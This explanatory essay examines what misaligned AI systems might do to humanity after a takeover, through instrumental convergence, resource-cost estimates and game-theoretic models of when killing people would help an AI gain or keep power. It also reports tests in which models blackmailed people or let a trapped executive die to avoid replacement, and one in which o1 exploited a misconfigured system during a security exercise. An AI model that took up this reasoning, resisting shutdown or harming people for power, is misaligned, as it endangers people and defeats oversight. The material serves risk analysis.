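# What would happen to humans after a misaligned AI takeover: extinction, disempowerment or preservation

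## What an AI takeover is, and what could become of people after it

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth without human consent. The worry is about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and would reject. What would happen to people after a takeover is a separate question from how likely one is. The proposed outcomes include the death of every person, a quiet life on a planet that people no longer govern, and conditions that many would consider worse than death.

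Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines AI takeover fairly narrowly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The AIs must go egregiously against their developers' intentions, and no other group of people may be controlling them, so a general's coup with obedient AI soldiers would not count. The AIs must also seize their power. Greenblatt would not call it a takeover if people gradually sold power to the AIs in deals that the AIs largely kept, or if digital descendants of people, such as emulated human minds, held an appreciable share of the power.

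An AI can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, but the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to get the reward. They also note that trainers can see what a system does but mostly cannot see why. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training and lead to different behaviour later. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

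Most writing on takeover assumes a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. Superintelligence requires more than artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent people, and they suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

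### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

The standard argument that a misaligned AI would seek power does not depend on the AI's particular goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated them with a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't win games while switched off, so if its only goal is to win at chess, it has reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has reason to gather space, time, matter and energy, which all help it play more chess, and no particular reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to adopt certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance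 of success for a very wide range of final goals. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal offers little protection, because an AI built to make 32 paperclips could keep rechecking its count with ever more equipment, provided that nothing else it valued had a better use for the equipment.

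This argument involves people only indirectly. Bostrom remarks that they might be threats to such an AI and are certainly physical resources. An AI whose only final goal was to calculate more decimals of pi could cooperate with people while that yielded more decimals, but would turn against them once it expected to do better without them. Bostrom thinks greater intelligence would not prevent this, because more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (he calls this the orthogonality thesis). Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be motivated by them. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether this would happen, and that a superintelligence might recognise such truths and still not act on them.

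The argument gives grounds for expecting a ruling AI to want matter, energy and no dangerous rivals, but it leaves open what else the AI might want, including some minor preference about people. Bostrom acknowledges that the reasoning gets complicated for an AI that is unsure whether other powerful agents exist, and that nobody fully understands where those considerations would lead.

### The range of fates

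The simplest outcome is that everyone dies. In another, a large share of humanity dies, perhaps in the struggle for control, and the rest survive. Survivors are disempowered if they are permanently unable to decide the future of their world, whether they live in comfort or in misery. This can happen without any deaths, and whether the planet is left intact or ruined. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter.

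An AI might also preserve the information in people's brains but not their bodies. It could scan the brains and either store the scans or run them as uploads, which are working computer emulations of particular people. Preservation covers all these cases, as well as deliberately keeping people alive. The AI might also keep people alive but rewire their brains until they strongly approved of it. Or it might make people suffer. Greenblatt thinks this is improbable, but he sees one way it could happen, in which an agent harms people as a threat against another party who cares about them.

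It is not obvious whether a person survives being rewired or uploaded by an AI, so counting deaths after a takeover requires a definition. Greenblatt counts a modification as death if the AI makes it without the person's informed consent and it either turns them into someone extremely different or is, in their own view, about as bad as dying. He counts scanning and uploading a person as death only if that person would object on reflection. Extinction then means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He does not call it extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to become something very unlike humans. An extinction still counts as one if the AI later simulates new human-like beings with no real connection to anyone now living.

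Under this rule, two worlds could look identical from outside, each full of contented uploads, yet the original people would count as survivors in one and as dead in the other, depending on what they would have accepted as survival. This is odd, but it seems acceptable in a definition that respects what people think about their own survival. It also means that two forecasters can agree on every physical event and still disagree about how many people died.

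### Existential catastrophe, and what "doom" refers to

Many of the published estimates concern something broader than extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude other animals or the successors of *Homo sapiens*. Ord's *The precipice* (2020) sorts these catastrophes by the outcome they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that remains intact in a terrible form with little or no value. A permanent takeover that leaves people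 alive can belong in the last category.

The definition is wide because extinction alone leaves out cases that seem about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in wretched conditions. That could be a disaster on the scale of extinction even if nobody died early. One definition she considers reasonable is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She finds it awkward that, under this definition, people living just after a takeover could not be certain that it was permanent, and so could not be certain that the catastrophe had happened. The same difficulty applies if the rulers are AIs.

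Greaves also shows that human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. If other intelligent, sentient beings replaced humans and lived well, the change need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. At least on that way of valuing things, a takeover could kill everyone without being an existential catastrophe, though it would still be terrible for the people killed. A takeover could also be an existential catastrophe even if it spared everyone.

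A "probability of doom" is therefore hard to interpret unless "doom" is defined. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of takeover at 40% and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone. Their probability of doom is 20% if "doom" means extinction by takeover, but 40% if it means losing control of the future for good and all the takeovers are permanent. Surveys can be ambiguous in the same way. Ord's *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), a book extract published in Nautilus, reports a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers in which half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effect of AGI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A respondent who expected people to live on in permanent subjection could reasonably have counted that outcome or left it out.

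### How much a ruling AI would own

Whether an AI would bother to spare people depends partly on what sparing them would cost, and the cost looks very different once one counts everything such an AI could reach. Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so there are galaxies that no ship or signal leaving Earth today could ever get to. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the boundary. It is a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, against 46.4 billion for the part of the universe that we can observe. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, and

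(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045,

so less than 5% of the galaxies now visible lie within reach. Ord calls this region the affectable universe; others say reachable universe. It still holds something like 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. The figures rest on the standard cosmological model, which Ord says is well supported but not settled. If the acceleration turned out not to last, the limit would loosen and an AI could reach more.

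An AI may need few resources to spread through space. Bostrom describes self-replicating probes, each of which lands, uses local material to build copies of itself and sends them on. The AI would need to build and launch only one successful probe, and its copies would spread outwards in a rough sphere until cosmic expansion put the remaining galaxies out of range. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, find that a civilisation spread across the stars could launch a project to settle the entire reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. Bostrom adds that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to do this, since it could use distant matter to defend the planet and to build computers for working out the planet's best use.

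Leaving Earth to people would take from such holdings one planet, around one star in 10²¹. The AI would probably lose more through delay. If it has to work around a living population, it may start expanding into space a little later, and galaxies move out of reach in the meantime. Ord puts the radius of the reachable region at 16.5 billion light years. On a map that fixes the galaxies in their present places, a signal that leaves a year late reaches one light year less far. This reduces the reachable volume by roughly one part in 5.5 billion, or three or four of the 20 billion galaxies, for each year of waiting. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the AIs' industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use up well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually have. The calculation above is consistent with his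 estimate, at least for an AI that values a galaxy gained late as much as one gained early.

An AI with no interest in people at all gains nothing by using resources to preserve them, even if doing so takes only a tiny share of what it has.

### Who disagrees with whom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the bleakest position. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that no existing plan would prevent this. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes some of the side effects they have in mind. An AI might use the atmosphere's oxygen for something else, run operations that give off a lot of waste heat, or make sure that nobody builds a competing AI. In their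 account, an AI with goals of its own and no active wish to protect people could do this without hating anyone.

Greenblatt also fears takeover and expects it would kill a great many people, but he finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has defended a similar view.

Others doubt that a takeover will happen. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on the goals of alignment research, quotes two prominent sceptics. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has said that superintelligence "will be under our control", and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, does not see how it could lead to human extinction. The reviewer at The Argument instead guesses that the leading laboratories will produce systems that are superintelligent in some respects but fall well short of general superintelligence. Yet she accepts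 that everybody would die if anyone did build the kind of superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

People who take the possibility of an AI takeover seriously disagree less about the outcome than their headline positions suggest. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if the AIs held effectively all power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to spare them, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He disagrees with them about whether those conditions would hold. He estimates that sparing people would take so few of the AIs' resources that they might do it out of very slight concern for people, or because some other party who wanted people alive offered them something in return.

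## Death as a side effect of industrial growth

An AI is indifferent to people if it doesn't care whether they live or die. Such an AI would have no wish to kill anyone. The argument that it would kill everyone anyway is based on what it would do with the planet. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) makes this argument only for a truly indifferent AI. He treats whether a real AI would be indifferent as a separate question, and says so repeatedly in replies to readers.

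### The living world as fuel

Soares first argues that living things store a lot of energy, which is why animals eat them, and that an AI could burn them for the same reason. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area, but warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. The AI could use the extra energy to think faster or launch its probes sooner, and so reach a few more galaxies.

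If the ratio is roughly right for land (the oceans hold far less living matter per square metre), the biosphere contains several decades' worth of humanity's present energy use. That would be a useful reserve for a young industry, but an industry ten thousand times the size of today's would use it up in a couple of days. Machinery that captured a third of the Sun's output would collect the same amount of energy in under a thousandth of a second. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano calls the gain a rounding error.

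Soares replies that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and will take the biosphere as long as harvesting it yields more energy than it uses. This argument works for an AI that pursues every net gain, however small, but less well for one with limited attention, which might leave a forest standing because clearing it is not worth the planning.

Power plants that overheat the planet would kill people whether or not the AI had made any decision about them. Christiano thinks that fast industrial growth would wreck the climate, and that this danger is much more important and more plausible than the loss of the Sun.

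### Waste heat and land

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how much this would warm an Earth-like planet whose energy use kept growing. Human energy use now releases about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a small amount next to the 2.7 watts of warming from greenhouse gases that people have added. By setting the heat that reaches the surface equal to the heat that leaves it, they get

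ΔT / T₀ = [1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S)]^(1/4) − 1.

T₀ is the average surface temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin or 15 °C, and ΔT is the warming. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3.

By this formula, a hundredfold increase in energy use warms the Earth by a little over 1 °C, and a thousandfold increase by about 11 °C. A ten-thousandfold increase warms it by about 80 °C, to an average temperature close to the boiling point of water. Balbi and Lingam find that a planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grows by 1% a year. An AI's industry might grow far faster. If its energy use started at today's human level and doubled every year, it would reach a thousand times that level in ten years and ten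 thousand times in a little over thirteen.

The formula is crude because it holds the atmosphere and clouds fixed. For one modest amount of regional heating, it gives 0.36 °C of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. But errors of this size hardly change the dates when growth is exponential. Even machines that gave off only a tenth as much heat would delay each threshold by three to four doublings.

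Solar power would heat the planet less than reactors would, because most of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the Earth anyway. Only the light that the ground would otherwise have reflected adds heat. In Balbi and Lingam's model, panels that covered a tenth of the Earth's surface and reflected a tenth of the light would capture about 760 times humanity's present energy use and warm the planet by about 2 °C, while reactors releasing the same amount of heat would warm it by about 9 °C. An AI could avoid some of the heat this way, but the panels would cover an area equal to about a third of the Earth's land and take ground and light that crops need.

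An AI would have its own reasons to move its industry off the planet well before the oceans boiled, since machines are harder to cool in hot surroundings and there is much more room in space to get rid of heat. This protects people only a little, because machines can run at temperatures that would kill everyone. An AI that looked after only its equipment could let the Earth get far too hot for people before it had any reason to stop.

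### Losing the Sun

Once the AI's industry had moved into space, the Sun would be its largest nearby source of energy. The usual proposal for capturing that energy is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. Soares points out that an AI that built one would kill people without touching them, because the Earth would freeze.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how long construction might take. In their design, an AI or any other builder would take the planet Mercury apart for material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels would power machines that launched material into space and made it into more collectors, which would power further launches. They assume that each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit, and that half of Mercury is usable. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone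 after 31 years and 85 days. Growth is slow at first and then extremely fast, so most of the planet's mass leaves in the last four years.

The finished mirrors would have enough area to cover a complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit. Allowing for the five years of processing, people on Earth would notice almost no change in sunlight for about three decades and would then lose most of it within a few years. Photosynthesis would stop. The land would freeze within months, although the oceans would hold their heat for much longer. The date depends heavily on the assumed five-year cycle. If each batch took six months, the whole job would take years instead of decades.

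An AI could build the swarm and still leave light for the Earth, and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out how little this would cost in a 2024 essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth intercepts only the light that falls on its disc. With an Earth radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, its share is

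(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares letting this light through to asking Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.

The gap in a swarm would have to be much larger than this share suggests. The Sun looks like a disc from the Earth, not a point, so at Mercury's distance any collector within a patch about 860,000 kilometres wide would block some of the light. That patch is about one part in 70,000 of the swarm. It moves as the Earth orbits, and no collector could avoid it permanently, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit twice. Collectors would have to steer aside or turn edge-on as they passed. Others farther out could catch the light that came through the gap but would miss the Earth, which would bring the loss back down towards Yudkowsky's figure. The gap would need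 continual upkeep, since broken collectors could drift into it and dim the Earth, but maintaining it would still take very few resources for anyone who wanted the Earth lit.

Yudkowsky was answering people who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He replies that Arnault doesn't hand out $77 merely because he can afford to. Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie, but his wealth would explain very little about the purchase compared with his wanting the cookie. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out before making three billion purchases, and there are far more than three billion things he could buy. Yudkowsky also denies that people could trade their work for the sunlight.

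### Whether an AI would want that much

All of this assumes that the AI keeps expanding. An AI that stopped at a few gigawatts of power would not need the Sun's energy and might never overheat the Earth.

Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect AIs to expand. If an AI company built a system that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and he thinks training them to do so also makes them persistent. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer security exercise. The program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the answer.

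That is good evidence of persistence. It is weaker evidence of wanting ever more resources, because the model's task had a definite end and nothing suggests it would have wanted more computers once it had the answer. Yudkowsky has two more general arguments that address this better. First, an AI with many different wants that training did not control probably has at least one that a little more energy could always help satisfy. Second, a lazy AI might build a successor that was not lazy, if that was the easiest way to get its work done. Modest behaviour today is therefore poor evidence of modest wants, although we can't tell from these arguments how often AIs would turn out like this.

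Greenblatt notes in his Redwood Research notes that an AI might not want fast growth and might even dislike change, but he doesn't think this makes much difference. If several AIs shared power and only some wanted to expand, those AIs would do so unless they all reached an agreement or the others fought to stop them. An AI that didn't want industrial growth could also kill people as a side effect of its other activities.

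### What it would cost to spare people

Yudkowsky's $77 figure is based on the Earth's share of one star's output. An AI that could reach 10²¹ stars would give up a far smaller share of its total energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight, about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹. Feeding people would take only a small part of that sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. This is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing food for them would take considerably more.

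For a patient AI, the larger loss is from the delay in starting to spread through space. David Matolcsi points out in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that the quickest way to start may be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would probably make it uninhabitable. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the relative loss from each year of delay at "about one part in five billion", close to the figure calculated earlier from the size of the reachable universe. He was giving humanity a reason not to rush into space, but the same figure applies to an AI.

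Matolcsi adds a complication. If alien civilisations are also expanding, each year of delay hands them some territory that the AI could have had. He argues that the nearest such civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise somebody would already have taken the Earth, and he concludes that a year's delay costs at most one part in a hundred million. (If aliens surrounded us at that distance, the loss by volume could be about three times as large.)

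Christiano, like Greenblatt, guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks it would be hours or days on the faster timelines that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. He estimates that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

The table expresses these estimates in parts per trillion of everything the AI could eventually reach. The last column shows the same share of Arnault's $170 billion.

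| What the AI accepts | Parts per trillion | Out of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter only, with a month's delay (Greenblatt's guess for the delay, at Ord's rate) | about 17 | about $3 |
| A habitable Earth (Greenblatt) | probably under 1,000 | under $170 |
| Not killing people for resources (Christiano) | 1 to 1,000 | $0.17 to $170 |
| One year's delay (Ord) | about 200 | about $34 |
| One year's delay, with aliens expanding too (Matolcsi's upper limit) | about 10,000 | about $1,700 |

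Ord's figure comes from cosmology and is fairly solid, but the lengths of the delay are guesses. Neither Greenblatt nor Christiano derives them from a model of how an AI's industry would grow, and Christiano says the answer depends a lot on how fast AI development goes. The guesses could be badly wrong and still matter little to a patient AI, because at Ord's rate it would lose only about 20 parts in a billion by waiting a century.

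The AI might also lose nothing from the delay. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would want to think at length before sending probes to places where it might lose control of them. It could leave people alone during that time and build its first factories on Mars.

An AI that cared only slightly about people might still keep them alive in whatever way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, which would take more than keeping them only as uploads. An AI could therefore save people's lives even if it cared too little to save the forests and the oceans.

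### When a low cost is not low enough

The disagreement about cheapness becomes clearer if we write down the AI's choice. Let c be the cost of sparing people, as a share of the value the AI would get from taking everything it could. Let v be the value it puts on their survival, on the same scale. Leaving aside other reasons to kill them, the AI spares people if

v > c.

For an indifferent AI with no outside incentive, v is zero, so it would not give up even a tiny amount of resources to spare people. Yudkowsky's point about Arnault is correct in this case. Christiano is also correct that, with c this small, even a very slight preference for people's survival or death would outweigh the value of the resources. He regards this as the crux and complains that Soares's essay does not address it. Soares replies that he was only explaining what happens when the AI has no preference at all.

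Greenblatt expects that a small reason to keep people alive would usually be enough, but also describes conditions in which it would fail. Some of these conditions vastly increase c.

One is impatience. The figures in the table assume that the AI values a galaxy equally whether it gets it now or later. If the AI instead discounts the future by 1% a year, a month's delay loses it about one part in 1,200 of what it values. That is roughly 50 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach in that month. Greenblatt sees trouble if a month's delay loses the AI much more than one part in a million, and a discount rate of 0.0012% a year would reach that level. So the claim that the AI would lose little by sparing people depends on it being extraordinarily patient, at least about when it starts.

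The Earth would also make up much more of what an impatient AI stood to gain, because it is the most convenient place to build the first factories and distant galaxies would hardly count. At a discount rate of 1% a year, something that arrives 2,000 years from now is worth about two billionths of the same thing today. Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, because the AI gets less out of a victory that takes time and has more reason to accept a deal from people beforehand. People would still face the same danger if an impatient AI did take over.

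Competition between AIs could have a similar effect. Suppose two AIs of equal size have industries that double every year, and they later divide the universe in proportion to their size. If one delays its growth by a month to protect people, it gets about 48.6% of the universe instead of 50%. Together the two AIs lose almost nothing, but the one that delayed loses about 3% of its share. If their industries double every month, it gets only a third of the universe. Both could avoid the loss by agreeing to delay together, so the danger depends on their being unable to make or verify such an agreement.

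Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, partly because a few days' lead could win one of them a much larger share of resources. Soares doubts they would fight over resources for long, since he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the winner would soon have no rivals and no need to hurry. People would then be safer from this danger, but only if the winner had some reason to want them alive.

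The AI might also want the Earth itself. Christiano gives the example of an AI that cares about turning this particular planet into a giant data centre. The 10²¹ other stars would be no substitute, and sparing the Earth could mean giving up much of what it wanted. People might still survive elsewhere if the AI took the trouble to move them.

Finally, an AI might want people to live and know that saving them would take few resources, but neglect to do it. Greenblatt points out that people and human organisations almost never do a good job of very small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work, because even small tasks take attention. He thinks an AI in the middle of a huge industrial expansion might do better, and he calls this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. He estimates a combined chance of around 20% that impatience, unmanaged competition,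 and neglect or error would defeat a small motivation to keep people alive.

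## Killing people to win power or keep it

An AI might kill people on purpose because they could stop it from taking power or could later take power back. It need not hate anyone to do this, just as it need not hate anyone to let its industry overheat the Earth or block the Sun. But a slight concern for people is less likely to prevent deliberate killings, because they would be useful to the AI, whereas it would gain nothing from the deaths its industry caused.

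### Why people might be in the way

The most direct reason for an AI to kill people is to win a struggle for control. But war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they agree about their odds of winning, both can usually do better by making a deal. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a standard model of war to this case. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what the two sides are fighting over. Each side can then expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

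The deal can fail because AIs are likely to become more powerful. If the AI's chance of winning is 30% this year and will be 90% next year, people can expect to get 56% of the total by fighting now but only 8% by fighting next year. The AI could promise to keep giving people half, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it was stronger. People therefore have a reason to attack early, and an AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Goldstein adds that such a war could be hard to limit. Human armies sometimes spare enemy civilians partly so that the enemy will spare theirs. AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, so people would have nothing comparable to offer in return.

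An AI might not be secure after taking over. In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt notes that people could still pose a slight threat to it, and that killing most of them might improve its chance of staying in power. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that, in the extreme case, killing everyone would guarantee that people posed no further threat.

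Even a small recurring risk matters to an AI that plans far ahead, because the risk accumulates. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that values each period's work 1% less than the last and faces a 1% chance in each period that people will switch it off. Cooperating is worth about 50 periods of work to this AI, and permanent control is worth about 99, so it gains by seizing control if it loses less than about 49 periods of work in doing so. The paper assumes that the attempt always succeeds. By the same arithmetic, a ruling AI that faced a 1% yearly chance of a successful uprising would have a strong reason to end that risk, though it could do so without killing anyone.

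People could also threaten an AI by building another one. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build a second if left alone, and that the second could be a real danger to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt, since they would try to evade the monitoring. An AI could have this motive even if it no longer feared an uprising, because a few researchers with enough computers might threaten a superintelligence that no human army could. However, the AI could take away the computers and leave the researchers alive.

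Competition can make an AI act sooner. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI that knows its developers will replace it with a new version may act against people even if it is unsure that its plan will work. An AI that expects a rival to seize power has a similar reason to hurry. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but has an 80% chance of being replaced or defeated before then. Waiting gives it only a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance, so it does better to act now. It would then make its attempt while it was still weak, when killing people is most likely to help.

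### Why a little goodwill may not protect people

Protecting people from industrial growth would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources, but if it spared them during a struggle for power, it could lose everything.

Let v again be the value that the AI puts on people's survival, as a share of the value of everything it could reach. Let P₁ be its chance of gaining and keeping power if it kills people, and P₂ its chance if it spares them. Assuming that people survive unless the AI kills them, it spares them if

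v > P₁ − P₂.

If mercy lowers the AI's chance of success from 95% to 94%, v has to be more than 0.01. Greenblatt estimates that one billionth would probably be enough to protect people from the AI's industry, so the threshold here is ten million times as high. Even a motivation of one part in a thousand, where his category of large motivations starts, would be ten times too small. He thinks extremely small motivations are unlikely to prevent many deaths of this kind, although an AI that had people's survival among its top priorities might kill far fewer people. An AI that refused to kill no matter what it stood to gain would not make this comparison.

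### Tests on current models

Anthropic's 2025 experiment "Agentic Misalignment" tested whether AI models would harm people to avoid being replaced. In the most extreme scenario, as Lawfare describes it, the model monitored a fictional company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. An executive became trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the automatic call for help had to pass through the model. According to VentureBeat, most of the models cancelled the alert and let the executive die, which prevented their replacement.

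In a milder scenario, a model could try to avoid replacement by threatening to reveal an affair, rather than by letting someone die. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers designed it so that one person's death would save the model from replacement, so we can infer little from the result about how often a model would face such a choice or what it would do in ordinary use. Most of the models cancelled the alert, but some did not, so Lawfare's commentary goes too far in concluding that current models appear to have virtually no hard limits when their own preservation or goals are at stake. The result does show that ordinary safety training had not reliably taught models to put a person's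 life ahead of their own continuation.

Later models did better, at least on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. When Anthropic trained an earlier model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics.

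It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a real emergency. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real situations. Anthropic also acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in other simulations and found that newer models from several developers still sometimes acted harmfully.

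### How much stronger the AI is

Killing people improves an AI's chances most when the outcome is in doubt. In his comment on Soares's essay, Christiano writes that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail. A weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out its threats. A very powerful AI would win whether or not it killed people. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people much lower than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources on security. Against an AI that strong, P₁ − P₂ is so small that very slight goodwill could protect people again.

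Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI could contain people using few resources by assigning several superintelligent police AIs to each person. These could also run the places where people lived. The commenter estimates that this would take little energy compared with what people's own bodies use. Even if the police used ten times as much energy as people's bodies do, guarding everyone alive would take only about 1/20,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Soares may still be right that killing people would be easier, but the difference would be tiny for an AI this powerful, and would lead it to kill people only if it cared almost nothing about them.

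Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models two sources of human leverage over an AI. The AI may need something people supply, or people may be able to harm it in a conflict. If the harm people can do stays the same while the AI's output grows, that harm amounts to a shrinking share of what the AI has. This weakens people's bargaining position, but also the AI's reason to kill them as a precaution.

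Mohseni recommends that people preserve their ability to harm or hinder AIs, because it will be their only leverage once AIs no longer need them. But the same ability gives an AI a reason to get rid of people. It helps people most if they can use it to deter an attack and the AI can't remove it by striking first.

Mohseni also accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. This exception would not cover an AI with insatiable goals, because people would still be in the way of its industry even once they were no longer a threat.

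### Attempts that fail

A weak AI is also more likely to fail at a takeover, and a failed attempt could kill a great many people. Greenblatt thinks such deaths are more likely with many rogue AIs, because at least one of them is then more likely to benefit from mass killing.

Several takeover attempts might fail before one succeeded. If each had a one-in-four chance of success, and people kept building similar AIs after every failure, there would be three failures on average before the first success. But people might well stop, because a failed attempt that killed millions would be a powerful argument for shutting down the most dangerous AI projects, and a shutdown could prevent a later takeover.

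Some of these deaths would therefore happen in scenarios where no AI ever takes over, so an estimate of how many people die if AIs take over would not count them. Greenblatt points out that safety measures could reduce deaths from failed attempts even if they did not prevent an eventual takeover.

### Whether the killing would stop partway

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, the writer John Clark Levin argued that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His main reason is that people would fight back rather than wait while machines boiled the oceans. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as bystanders while billions more lived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to avoid killing them by accident afterwards. Levin thinks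 few AIs would fall in that range.

He also argues that human defences tend to hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Airliner accidents show a similar pattern. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and few kill a proportion in between.

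The comparison with airliners is weak because nobody in a crash chooses how many people will die, whereas an AI could stop killing once it had no reason to continue. As people lost their armies, factories and computers, the survivors would become less of a threat, so an AI with too little goodwill to spare the first billion people might still spare the last billion. Wars often end well short of extermination. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, which falls within the intermediate range of 1% to 99% on Levin's scale.

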